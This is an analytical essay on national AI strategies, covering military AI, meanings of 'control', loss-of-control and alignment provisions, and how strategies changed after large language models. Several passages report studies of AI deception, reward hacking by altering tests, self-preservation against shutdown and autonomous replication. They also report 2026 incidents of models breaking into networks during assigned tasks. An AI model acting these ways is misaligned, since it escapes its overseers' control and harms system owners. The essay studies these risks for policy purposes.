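A government can expect AI to transform war without expecting any country to gain a permanent advantage. Hegseth predicted that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", but he also called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future". The armed forces would have to win that race every year, so the advantage he describes is incremental, even though he uses the word "dominance" throughout. The Chinese white paper is even further from claiming a decisive advantage, because it predicts a new form of war and expresses concern that China would be late to it.

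LLMs changed who is supposed to use military AI more than what it is for. Hicks's strategy, cleared for publication seven months after ChatGPT's release, set no goal for LLMs, although the Pentagon created a task force on generative AI that August. Three years earlier, military AI had mostly meant specialised programs for analysts and mechanics. Hegseth's plan gives everyone from clerks to generals a general-purpose assistant and has agents carry out chains of tasks. The expected benefit is still faster decisions, though an agent that plans in seconds has to wait for imagery, an officer's decision and the missile.

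### Strategies as signals

In *“Autonomous weapons” as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play*, Bächle and Bareis (2022) argue that governments also use military strategies and related documents to reassure their own citizens, deter rivals and avoid binding rules. They read 25 American and 13 Chinese documents, including papers for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The vagueness of "autonomous weapon" helps governments do this, because people have applied the term to everything from landmines to humanoid robots. A government can therefore denounce one kind of autonomous weapon while it continues to develop another.

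On one reading, American officials portray their country as a rightful leader under threat. In a 2015 speech on using technology to offset rivals' strengths, the deputy secretary of defence warned that the country's ability to overmatch its opponents was eroding. At the UN talks, American diplomats also promised that better awareness and accuracy would spare civilians. On the same reading, China once behaved as an underdog, looking for a few weapons its enemy feared most, and now presents itself as a power that has caught up.

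The Chinese half of this conclusion fits badly with the 2019 white paper in their sample, in which the government said outright that its army lagged far behind. They might reply that admitting weakness is also a signal, and suits a country that wants to look peaceful while it rearms. But if claims of strength and admissions of weakness both count as signalling, the theory would fit any text. They also relied on official translations and chose documents that Beijing addressed to foreigners, so their sample leaves out the debates among PLA officers, where the larger claims about intelligentised war appear.

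Some of their American evidence is weaker than it looks. They noticed that a Congressional Research Service paper on autonomous weapons had replaced "potential U.S. adversaries" with "U.S. competitors" in 2021, and took this as a carefully planned hardening of Washington's tone. But "competitors" is arguably the milder word, and the Service's analysts brief members of Congress and do not speak for the Pentagon.

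## Do the documents mention loss of control or alignment?

Several governments have written about losing control of advanced AI, usually in a sentence or two, but few have backed these statements with funding or a legal duty. These passages are slow to find because officials use the word "control" far more often for other things.

### Three meanings of "control"

In defence documents, "control" usually refers to human control of weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping likewise affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

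In industrial policy, officials more often use "control" to mean a state's control over a technology and the firms that supply it. The standard Chinese phrase is 安全可控, "secure and controllable". In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks that 75% of their information technology should be secure and controllable by 2019, which foreign suppliers took as pressure to replace their products with Chinese ones. American officials want this kind of control too. In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful military uses.

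Loss of control of an AI system is a separate problem from reliance on foreign technology. A government that made all its chips at home and owned all its models could still be unable to correct or stop a system that had learned the wrong goal.

| Meaning | Who might lose control, and of what | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of weapons | Commanders, of the decision to use force | "Human judgment over the use of force" |
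| State control of technology | A government, of chips, software and suppliers | "Secure and controllable" |
| Loss of control | Everyone, of an AI system that nobody can direct, correct or stop | "Evasion of human control" |

"Loss of control" can mean something other than AI escaping human control. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive refers to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning that an enemy might hijack a weapon. In most policy writing, "alignment" means that plans, budgets or allies fit together. Azin and Zandhessami's study of national strategies, for example, has the word in its title and is about how well goals match funding.

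### General AI in three early strategies

In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the Chinese plan, "controllable" occurs three times, but never in reference to a system that people cannot stop. The State Council promised "safe, reliable, and controllable development" after listing disruptions to jobs, law, privacy and international relations. It also called for "secure and controllable" applications in the same sentence as occupying the commanding heights of technology, where the meaning is closer to state control over a technology. The third use is in a passage on supervising AI, where the near-term worry was employment and the long-term worry was social ethics.

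The State Council came closer to describing loss of control in another phrase, when it called for China to study "major international common problems such as robot alienation". In Marxist vocabulary, alienation is the process by which things people have made come to dominate them, so the phrase may well refer to machines that turn against their makers. The plan does not explain the term and attaches only a general promise of international cooperation to it. Elsewhere it sets researchers the goal of combined human and machine systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", with no warning about what might follow. The Chinese term that officials now apply to AGI appears only once in the plan, in a list of research topics, also with no mention of danger.

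Russia's strategy of October 2019 is more explicit. CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), an English translation of Putin's decree, includes in its definitions methods aimed at "artificial general intelligence, aka strong artificial intelligence". A later paragraph describes this as AI that could solve varied problems, think, interact and adapt as a person does. It says that creating such AI might bring benefits but also "negative consequences caused by the social and technological changes" that come with AI. That wording is broad enough to cover mass unemployment, and nothing in the paragraph describes a system evading its operators. Putin ordered the government to fund the strategy every year from 2020 to 2030 and to report to him annually, but the order earmarks nothing for the risks of general AI.

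Russian officials have used the idea more often since then. According to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), the amendments of February 2024 added a definition of strong AI. Putin said in a speech that December that he expected systems that could outmatch people in key activities, as reported in TASS's *Putin says 'strong AI' may appear soon*. A law of July 2026 defines large models by their ability to perform many intellectual tasks at a human level. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the definition covers programs that make decisions or forecasts for targets a human operator has set. American law has a similar phrase, "human-defined objectives". Both definitions assume that people set the aims, which loss of control puts in doubt.

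Britain was the first of the three to connect general AI with alignment. In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, the government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that pursues the wrong aims, and the unforeseeable changes such AI would bring. The rest of the passage covers present dangers such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure, then returns to the risks of "unsafe future versions of the technology itself".

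The UK government attached two tasks to the passage, the last of ten in the chapter on governing AI. The Office for AI, a small existing unit, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety, for example by finding out how much technical expertise the government had. Officials would also work with defence staff and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Neither task came with a budget or a deadline. The government announced funding in April 2023, with £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. That taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. ChatGPT probably influenced these decisions more than the 2021 passage did, though the passage shows that some officials had thought about the problem before it drew wide attention.

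### Does no official document address AGI?

The Russian and British passages bear on a claim in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), which examined official texts from eleven countries, the European Union and several international organisations and concluded that none addressed AGI. If that were right, governments would have said almost nothing about the systems that raise the most serious worries about loss of control.

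Their keyword count cannot test the claim. They measured how often ten keywords appeared as a share of all words in each country's documents. The keywords were risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, ethic and explainable. "Control", "alignment" and "AGI" are not among them, so a document could discuss loss of human control at length without scoring any higher. The conclusion about AGI must therefore come from reading the documents or from a separate search, which they do not describe.

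The counts are also fragile. For China, every score above zero is a multiple of about 0.046%. A text of roughly 2,150 words would produce that pattern if it used "risk" once, "privacy" twice and "safe" three times. The result that China cares little about risk would then depend on one use of the word in one short regulation.

The choice of documents matters more. For China, Koundouri and colleagues include rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and AI weather services, but not the 2017 national plan. For the United States, they use two budget-office memoranda from April 2025 on how agencies should use and buy AI. For Britain, they use the January 2025 action plan and a House of Lords bill. The sentence from Britain's 2021 strategy refutes their abstract, which extends the finding to these countries' official AI documents in general. It does not strictly refute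 the finding for their sample, which leaves out that strategy.

Russia's 2019 decree, however, is on their own list, with a link to CSET's English translation, and it mentions AGI by name twice. They may have searched only for the abbreviation, or they may not have searched this text at all, since Russia has no row in their table of keywords. They also word their conclusion in two ways, saying in one place that AGI "is not addressed" and in another that the term does not appear. The second claim is wrong. The first is defensible if "addressed" means that a government set out what it would do, because Russia only defined general AI and noted that it might have bad effects.

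Koundouri and colleagues offer two explanations for the silence. Lawmakers may think that existing law is enough, or they may be waiting until somebody has built AGI. They also acknowledge that AGI has no consistent working definition, which suggests a third explanation. Officials drafting a binding rule may avoid a term they cannot define and write about particular abilities instead, as Biden's staff did in 2023.

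### A definition, a declaration and a law

Biden's October 2023 order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined "dual-use foundation models" as large models, trained on broad data, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, powerful hacking, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation.

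The wording could describe either a criminal who uses a model to hide from regulators or a model that hides from its developers. Another part of the order makes it more likely that the second reading was intended, at least in part. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to tell the government about any tests they had run for several dangers, including "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", which concerns what the model itself might do.

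This passage came with a legal duty. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to have the Commerce Department require reports from developers. At first the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The order also required owners to report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ calculations a second. Running perfectly, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to reach the threshold for models. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in 2024 but never completed it, and Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

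Two days after Biden signed, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. The United States and China signed, as did eight of the eleven countries that Koundouri and colleagues studied. The signatories took on no legal duties, but they agreed to cooperate on research and to meet again. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular scientific review by experts from many countries.

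The European Union then put the idea into law. A recital in its AI Act of 2024 repeats the Bletchley phrase about control and alignment almost word for word, and mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals create no duties by themselves, but the Act's articles require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The accompanying Code of Practice names loss of control as one of four such risks (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, 2026). Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office supervises them. No national strategy described here is backed by rules this strong. The Act has one of the two highest scores for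 "risk" on Koundouri and colleagues' list.

### China's framework and South Korea's institute

China's main statement on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national committee for cybersecurity standards published in September 2024. It sorts AI risks into types and proposes a response to each. The last item under ethical risks is that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". This loss-of-control scenario goes further than anything in the American documents.

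Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, made the subject more prominent. The committee added preventing loss of control to the basic principles and wrote that AI should always remain under human control. It used the word 失控 ("out of control"), which is easily distinguished in Chinese from 可控 ("controllable"). English translations make the difference less clear. Neither version is binding, but the committee also writes technical standards, which Chinese regulators sometimes make compulsory, so the framework could shape later rules. The framework is a safety document and has no budget. China's plans for spreading AI, which do have targets, cover loss of control much more briefly.

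South Korea gave the problem directly to an institution, its AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research centre. Its remit covers the technology's limitations, misuse by people and possible loss of control. A framework law, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis and requires developers of very large models to manage the risks. The institute has many other jobs, including testing products and helping Korean companies meet foreign rules, so its existence does not show how many people are working on loss of control. But because the problem is in its remit, its staff can take it up as models improve, without waiting for somebody to notice a sentence in a strategy.

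### Two American passages since 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. The plan says researchers often cannot do this, which makes a system's behaviour hard to predict. It recommends a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk projects, with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Science Foundation. It also proposes events where academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

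In this plan, "control" means control over the behaviour of AI. The plan's stated reason for the research is that unpredictable models are difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Stopping a model from deceiving its operators would require much the same research, so the stated motive may not matter much except to the budget, which could be cut once models are reliable enough to use in ordinary conditions. The plan names the agencies that should lead the work but does not specify funding, and its recommendations impose no duty on companies.

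The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 contains the most direct sentence on alignment in any of these documents. Hegseth told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Readers outside the Pentagon took this to mean AI systems that do not do what their users intend. He may instead have meant agreement between offices, which officials also call alignment, since the sentence comes in a passage about speed and bureaucratic delay. The practical effect is similar either way, because the strategy treats testing rules as barriers that a board can waive. If he did mean AI systems, he had considered alignment and decided to accept the risk, which gives critics a clearer position to argue with than silence would.

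In the White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, the six companies promised to monitor their models' alignment. The pledge is voluntary and leaves the monitoring to the companies.

### "Human control" after the leaders' talks

After Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, their governments described human control in different ways. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that some joint guardrails were necessary but gave no details. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI.

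Bessent was talking about human control of weapons, though his wording was slightly broader and could also cover planning and intelligence. The Chinese sentence is not limited to these uses. It most naturally refers to loss of control, because it closely matches wording on that subject in the 2025 safety framework, but it is vague enough to include weapons or the Party's authority over Chinese AI companies. Each government could therefore endorse the other's sentence without accepting the same obligation.

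Neither statement created an obligation, and Bessent's version does not appear in any written text the two sides released after the talks. After an earlier summit, in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Officials could use that channel for a runaway AI system as well as for a drone that fired by mistake, if they agree in advance what counts as an incident.

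### Reasons for saying little

A minister could defend leaving loss of control out of a national strategy by pointing out that disinformation, fraud and job losses are already doing harm. Most countries do not build frontier models and could not correct one, so a paragraph on alignment would not commit them to anything. The terms are also contested. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), an account of a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol, records that some experts think AGI is too incoherent or distant an idea to deserve policymakers' attention now. Sam Altman, whose company is trying to build AGI, has called it "not a super useful term".

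The evidence is also weaker than the public debate suggests. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. They asked whether each study really measured the property, covered its full range and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. Three of them scored every study separately and settled differences by majority vote. A study rated "insufficient" on any of the three criteria counted as speculative.

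| Property | Meaning | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to reach a goal | Weakly plausible, from seven assessments |
| Reward hacking | Earning the reward without doing the task, such as altering tests | Weakly plausible, from two studies that agree |
| Goal misgeneralization | Learning an aim that fits the training but fails elsewhere | Weakly plausible |
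| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or change | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals with little supervision | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself to other computers | Speculative, from two studies that conflict |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and whether it is in a test | Weakly implausible, with studies on both sides |

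The reviewers judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, and did not trust any study's results to carry over fully to real use. They also think their sample leans towards dramatic findings, because they chose studies partly for their influence. On these grounds, a government with a limited budget might reasonably deal with other risks first.

### Why silence is hard to defend

"Weakly plausible" is a grade for the evidence and does not mean that the event is unlikely. In most cases the grade was low because the experiments were artificial, and few of them had found the property absent. If a model deceives a researcher in an invented office scenario, the experiment cannot show whether the model is copying a pattern from its training data or doing what it would do in a real office.

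Better experiments may never settle the most serious questions. To learn whether a model could copy itself across the internet and resist removal, researchers would have to let it try, and no responsible laboratory would do that. Uuk and colleagues conclude that the strongest evidence may be out of reach for the most dangerous properties, even if models have them. A government that demands such evidence before it acts is in effect waiting for an accident. It is fair to object that the same reasoning could support spending on almost any imagined catastrophe, but laboratory tests have already produced positive results for most of these properties.

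The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025. Newer models often produce reasoning that mentions the possibility of a test, so the review's conclusion about situational awareness is probably out of date. The incidents that preceded the White House accord happened on real computer systems, unlike the experiments. A model that breaks into a network while carrying out its assigned task has not necessarily resisted correction, but it has entered a system its developers did not intend it to enter.

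The review advises regulators neither to dismiss the risk nor to take resources from better-established ones. It recommends steady investment in realistic testing, independent evaluators and incident reporting. Much of this work would be useful even if loss of control never happened, since tests of persuasion and replication also show what criminals could do with a model. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, so the cautious verdict is not what one might expect the institute to want. The institute also paid for the Capitol meeting, which makes the conclusions there easier to discount. Participants worried that the US government was unprepared, and the Federation listed war games and contingency plans for loss-of-control incidents among its policy options.

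This advice suits some governments better than others. The United States, China and Britain have companies or institutes working directly with the most capable models, so they can run the tests, and a strategy that omits the subject leaves out work they could be doing. A country that only buys AI can do less, but it can still ask suppliers for test results and help to write international standards. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which required little of them and gave them a place in the discussion.

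Uuk and colleagues also left out gradual loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. This can happen without deceptive AI, and it is the form of loss of control that national strategies affect most directly. A government that sets a target for how many firms or offices will use AI agents is deciding how quickly to hand over work. It could state in the same document which decisions people must still be able to make without the agents.

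## What changed after large language models?

Since ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, governments have written much more in their strategies about computing power and the companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", models. They still want AI mainly for economic growth. Safety became a prominent theme in 2023 but received less attention in 2025.

The fairest way to see what changed is to compare strategies from the same country. Britain, Singapore and Canada each published a national AI strategy before ChatGPT and a new one after it.

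### Britain

| | National AI Strategy, September 2021 | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | Growth, and keeping an early lead in research | Growth, and fear of falling behind the United States and China |
| Measure of success | More discoveries, the most growth from AI, the most trusted rules; no figures | 50 recommendations, most with delivery dates |
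| Computing power | A review of what the country needs | At least 20 times more public capacity by 2030 |
| Frontier models | A short section on the possibility and risks of AGI | Partnerships with frontier companies; British "national champions" |
| Picture of advantage | Economic | Economic, plus influence over how others build AI |

In 2021 the UK government thought that rapid technological change might weaken the dominance of the United States and China in science, and saw an opening for Britain. By 2025 ministers were more worried. In the UK Government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), they wrote that a few frontier companies were "set to wield outsized global influence" and that Britain had limited time to secure a stake. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, divided the world into countries that would make and export AI breakthroughs and countries that would have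 to buy them. This view is close to leading-sector theory, which Ding opposes, although the plan also has a long chapter on adoption.

The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, argues that Britain needs a stake in frontier AI, while admitting that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years. If progress slows, Britain will still benefit from the data centres and skills it has paid for. If progress continues, a country with no frontier companies may find that choices about the future of science and work are "made entirely outside our borders". Clifford calls this an asymmetric bet, because investing too little could do much more harm than investing too much. The reasoning works only if a medium-sized country can buy real influence with the money it has. Ministers have set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI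 Unit to support British companies, which is far less than the American laboratories spend. The law firm Wiggin notes that the plan also aims for frontier research to take place in Britain, and Google DeepMind's London headquarters may give the government more influence than the fund does.

The change is easiest to measure in computing power. In 2021 ministers admitted that Britain's large computers lagged behind those of the United States, China, Japan and Germany, and promised a study. Clifford asked for a twentyfold increase and warned that even this would only let Britain keep pace. According to a UK Government infographic on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), capacity rose from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025. The government has committed £2 billion to reaching 420 by 2030, 20 times the 2025 level. These figures count calculations at the low precision that AI uses, so they are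 not comparable with those for Russian and European supercomputers. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, was still modest about data centres, saying "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

Ministers wrote the first of the two British documents, while the second is an outsider's report, partly in the first person, whose subject ministers had defined as AI's opportunities. Some of its enthusiasm for start-ups may be Clifford's own. But the government accepted nearly all his recommendations, and the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) reported that 38 of the 50 had been met. In that report, Kendall went further than Clifford, calling AI a driver of "economic strength and hard power", and set a new goal of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7.

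### Singapore and Canada

Singapore published its first strategy in November 2019 and replaced it with *National AI Strategy 2.0* in December 2023. Canada renewed its 2017 research programme with money from the 2021 budget, launched the new phase in June 2022, and published an entirely new strategy on 4 June 2026.

| | Singapore 2019 | Singapore 2023 | Canada 2022 | Canada 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
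| Reason for acting | Better services and a stronger economy | AI has become a necessity | Turning research into products | Growth, public trust and less reliance on foreign suppliers |
| Measure of success | Five national projects, such as border clearance and predicting chronic disease | 15 actions; 15,000 AI specialists, about triple the number | Researchers, standards and commercial use | 60% of businesses using AI by 2034 |
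| Computing power | Not among the five "enablers" | One of ten "enablers" | A small sum for researchers | A public supercomputer and large Canadian-controlled data centres |
| Frontier models | Not a theme | Generative AI is a main reason for the new strategy | Not a theme | "Strategic assets" to keep in Canada |
| Picture of advantage | Economic | Economic, with excellence in chosen fields | Economic | Economic, plus AI sovereignty |

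Singapore's aims changed less than its sense of urgency. In 2019 officials chose five practical projects and planned for the country to be good at applying AI by 2030. In December 2023 they argued that people and firms could no longer treat AI as optional, and shifted their focus from individual projects to what every project needs, such as chips, data and trained staff. That month they also announced S$70 million for a language model suited to South-East Asia, whose languages the American models handled poorly. In early 2024 the finance minister promised over S$1 billion for AI over five years. Singapore, a city of six million people, wants reliable access to a technology that larger countries control, and is not trying to overtake anyone.

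Canada's second document is much broader than its first, so the comparison is rougher. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) starts from the problem that Canada helped to invent modern AI but hardly uses it. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. In an international survey, Canada came 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy and 42nd on trust in AI. Ministers concluded that people will not adopt what they do not trust, and made trust the strategy's guiding idea.

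The 12% and 60% figures are not directly comparable, because the first refers to firms that use AI in making their product and the second to firms that have "adopted AI tools". Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized firms have already tried generative AI, so the government could reach 60% partly by counting light use. The government also promises a 3% rise in GDP, "representing nearly $200 billion". Three per cent of Canada's present output is about C$100 billion, so the larger sum presumably adds up several years of gains. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) puts the new and previously announced spending at more than C$2 billion.

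The chapter on AI sovereignty covers computing power, data and research talent. Canadian industry may need 5.5 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, and companies in talks with the government have offered to build 850 megawatts, about 15% of that. The government will welcome American cloud companies, but it also wants a Canadian alternative that cannot be "restricted or withdrawn" by a foreign government. Within two weeks of publication, the American restriction on Anthropic's Mythos model showed that this worry was realistic. The government will also take shares in promising Canadian AI companies through a C$500 million fund. In the announcement by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said the aim was to keep more of the value of AI in Canada.

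### More strategies after ChatGPT?

Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 strategies, including updates, and the counts by year of publication do not show a rush of new ones.

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

Governments published the most of these strategies in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They published 25 in 2020 to 2022 and 23 in 2023 to 2025, so the pace hardly changed. The smaller peak of 12 in 2024 may have come from ministers who saw ChatGPT, ordered a strategy and received it a year or two later. It may also have come from ordinary five-year renewal of the 2019 plans. Renewal cannot be the whole explanation, because Stanford HAI found that more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, many of which had no earlier plan to renew. The African Union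 adopted its continental strategy that July, which may have encouraged its members. The 2024 sample has only 12 documents, all in English, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Faveri and Bhasin also write that second-generation plans give more weight to computing power, sovereign data, safety frameworks and training. Britain and Canada fit this description well, and Singapore mostly does. However, they make this claim as background, and it did not come from their coding. Their codebook has no entry for computing power, which they suggest adding in future work. Nobody has yet measured how common the change is across all 95 countries with a strategy.

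### The rise and retreat of "safety"

The summits that began at Bletchley Park show how governments' vocabulary changed.

| Summit | Name | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | A declaration on the risks of the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety commitments by 16 companies; plans for a network of safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without American or British support |
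| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | A declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, with American support |

At the Seoul summit, companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised to set risk limits and to stop developing any model they could not keep within them. Nine months later in Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the other leaders he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Britain, by contrast, refused to sign the Paris statement, complaining that it did too little on national security. India, which hosted the New Delhi summit and hoped to speak for developing countries, focused mostly on access, skills and public services. The scientific review started by the Bletchley summit is still called the *International AI Safety Report*.

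Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network of safety institutes planned at the Seoul summit later became the International Network for AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Canada kept the old name, and its 2026 strategy gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million, the same as its starting budget in 2024.

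Britain cut back its use of the word "safety" more than its safety work. The renamed AI Security Institute received £240 million in the 2025 spending review. By January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers, had tested 30 frontier models and was running an international project on alignment, a subject that goes beyond crime and cyberattacks. The government retreated more clearly on legislation. In January 2025 it promised to consult on a law to deal with "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models, but it had not done so by the end of that year.

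The AI incidents of 2026 reversed part of the retreat from AI safety, mainly in the United States. The White House accord, which followed the models' break-ins, goes further than the Seoul commitments in one respect: it gives each company's board a part in oversight. The administration held a ceremony for the accord, although its vice-president had dismissed AI safety in Paris. But the accord is voluntary, and its official title mentions "Super Intelligence" but not safety. The British institute still had its 2025 name in December 2026.

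The incidents also cannot explain everything that happened that year. The June order brought back American testing of models before release because of Mythos's hacking ability, and it came before Anthropic disclosed the first break-in. Canada's strategy came out two days later. Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* reports that Ottawa first signalled a focus on adoption, and that public debate then moved towards safety and social effects. The next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, will be the first since the incidents, so it will be a better test of whether other governments have changed their minds.

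### Did language models cause the changes?

LLMs are the best explanation for the new attention to computing power. Developers had found that these models improved fairly predictably when trained on more data with more chips, so ministers could now connect buying chips with getting a better product. Britain announced a public computing resource for AI in March 2023, Singapore made computing power one of its priorities that December, and Canada promised about C$2 billion for it in April 2024. All three acted within eighteen months of ChatGPT's release. Each was still governed by the party that had been in power in 2021, so a change of ruling party doesn't explain the shift.

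Interest in computing power was not entirely new. In 2021, British ministers had already listed it among four main drivers of progress, along with people, data and finance. The review they ordered was under way in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and its recommendations led to the March 2023 announcement. LLMs probably led the government to commit more money and decide sooner.

The sequence is easier to follow in the European Union. The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Member states were already discussing such rules in 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of foundation models, with extra rules for systems like ChatGPT. Comparing the EU's documents by theme is less helpful. In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey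 and colleagues (2025) used software to group the sentences of eight EU documents by subject, then interpreted the results themselves. They found a move from ethics to enforcement after the Act. But the four early documents are advice from an expert group, while the later ones are the Act and the guidance on complying with it, so the later ones would mention enforcement more whatever happened to the technology.

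The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so a simple comparison of documents from before and after 2022 cannot separate the effects of the two events. The controls probably help explain China's push for adoption. They explain less about Britain and Canada, which could still buy the chips they wanted, although every government may have learned from the controls that a supplier's state can cut off chips. The two causes also overlap, because American officials aimed the controls at the kind of chips that developers use to train large models.

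Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 explains much in the defence documents, especially their interest in cheap drones and in connecting sensors to weapons, but little in the civil strategies. Clifford cited growth, public services and influence over technology, and Singapore cited necessity and skills. Canada ties its new strategy to its defence industry, but as one consideration among many.

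The change of government explains only part of the change in Britain's AI strategy. Labour won the election of July 2024, and Kyle commissioned Clifford that same month, according to the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The new government certainly chose the emphasis on growth, but the Conservatives had already planned to expand computing power. Labour shelved £1.3 billion of their computing projects in August 2024, then promised a twentyfold expansion five months later. The governing party is an equally poor guide to policy on safety. Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) reports that the Conservatives had decided against an AI law, but that rumours spread towards the end of their term that they would legislate on frontier models after all. Singapore is the best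 comparison, because the People's Action Party has governed throughout. Its strategy changed in much the same direction as Britain's, more than a year earlier.

A change of government explains the American retreat from safety language. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours and sent Vance to the Paris AI summit three weeks later. LLMs had become more capable, which should have led to more safety language. Politics had a more accidental effect in Canada. The University of Georgia's *Canada's new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now* notes that the government's AI bill died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025.

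The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed close to the best American models at a much lower reported cost. Clifford's plan had come out a week earlier and Singapore's strategy more than a year earlier, so R1 cannot have influenced either. It more plausibly influenced later texts, such as the European Commission's claim in April 2025 that the AI race was far from over. It also gave governments a reason to favour open models, which Canada's new strategy recommends as a way to avoid depending on a few suppliers.

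None of these four explanations accounts well for Canada's emphasis on sovereignty. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on Canadian goods and talked repeatedly of making the country the 51st state. Solomon's foreword calls Canadian sovereignty "deeply challenged", and the strategy plans an alliance with Germany and other partners as an alternative to "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). With LLMs, Canada had a new kind of foreign product to depend on, and the quarrel with Washington made that dependence look dangerous.

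## Do the documents show what governments believe?

A published AI strategy is fairly good evidence of what a government has decided to do. It is weaker evidence of the government's reasons, and weakest on how capable ministers expect AI to become and what they expect the leading country to gain. The phrases that attract most attention, such as "dominance" and "winning the race", mostly concern these expectations.

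### Reasons for doubt

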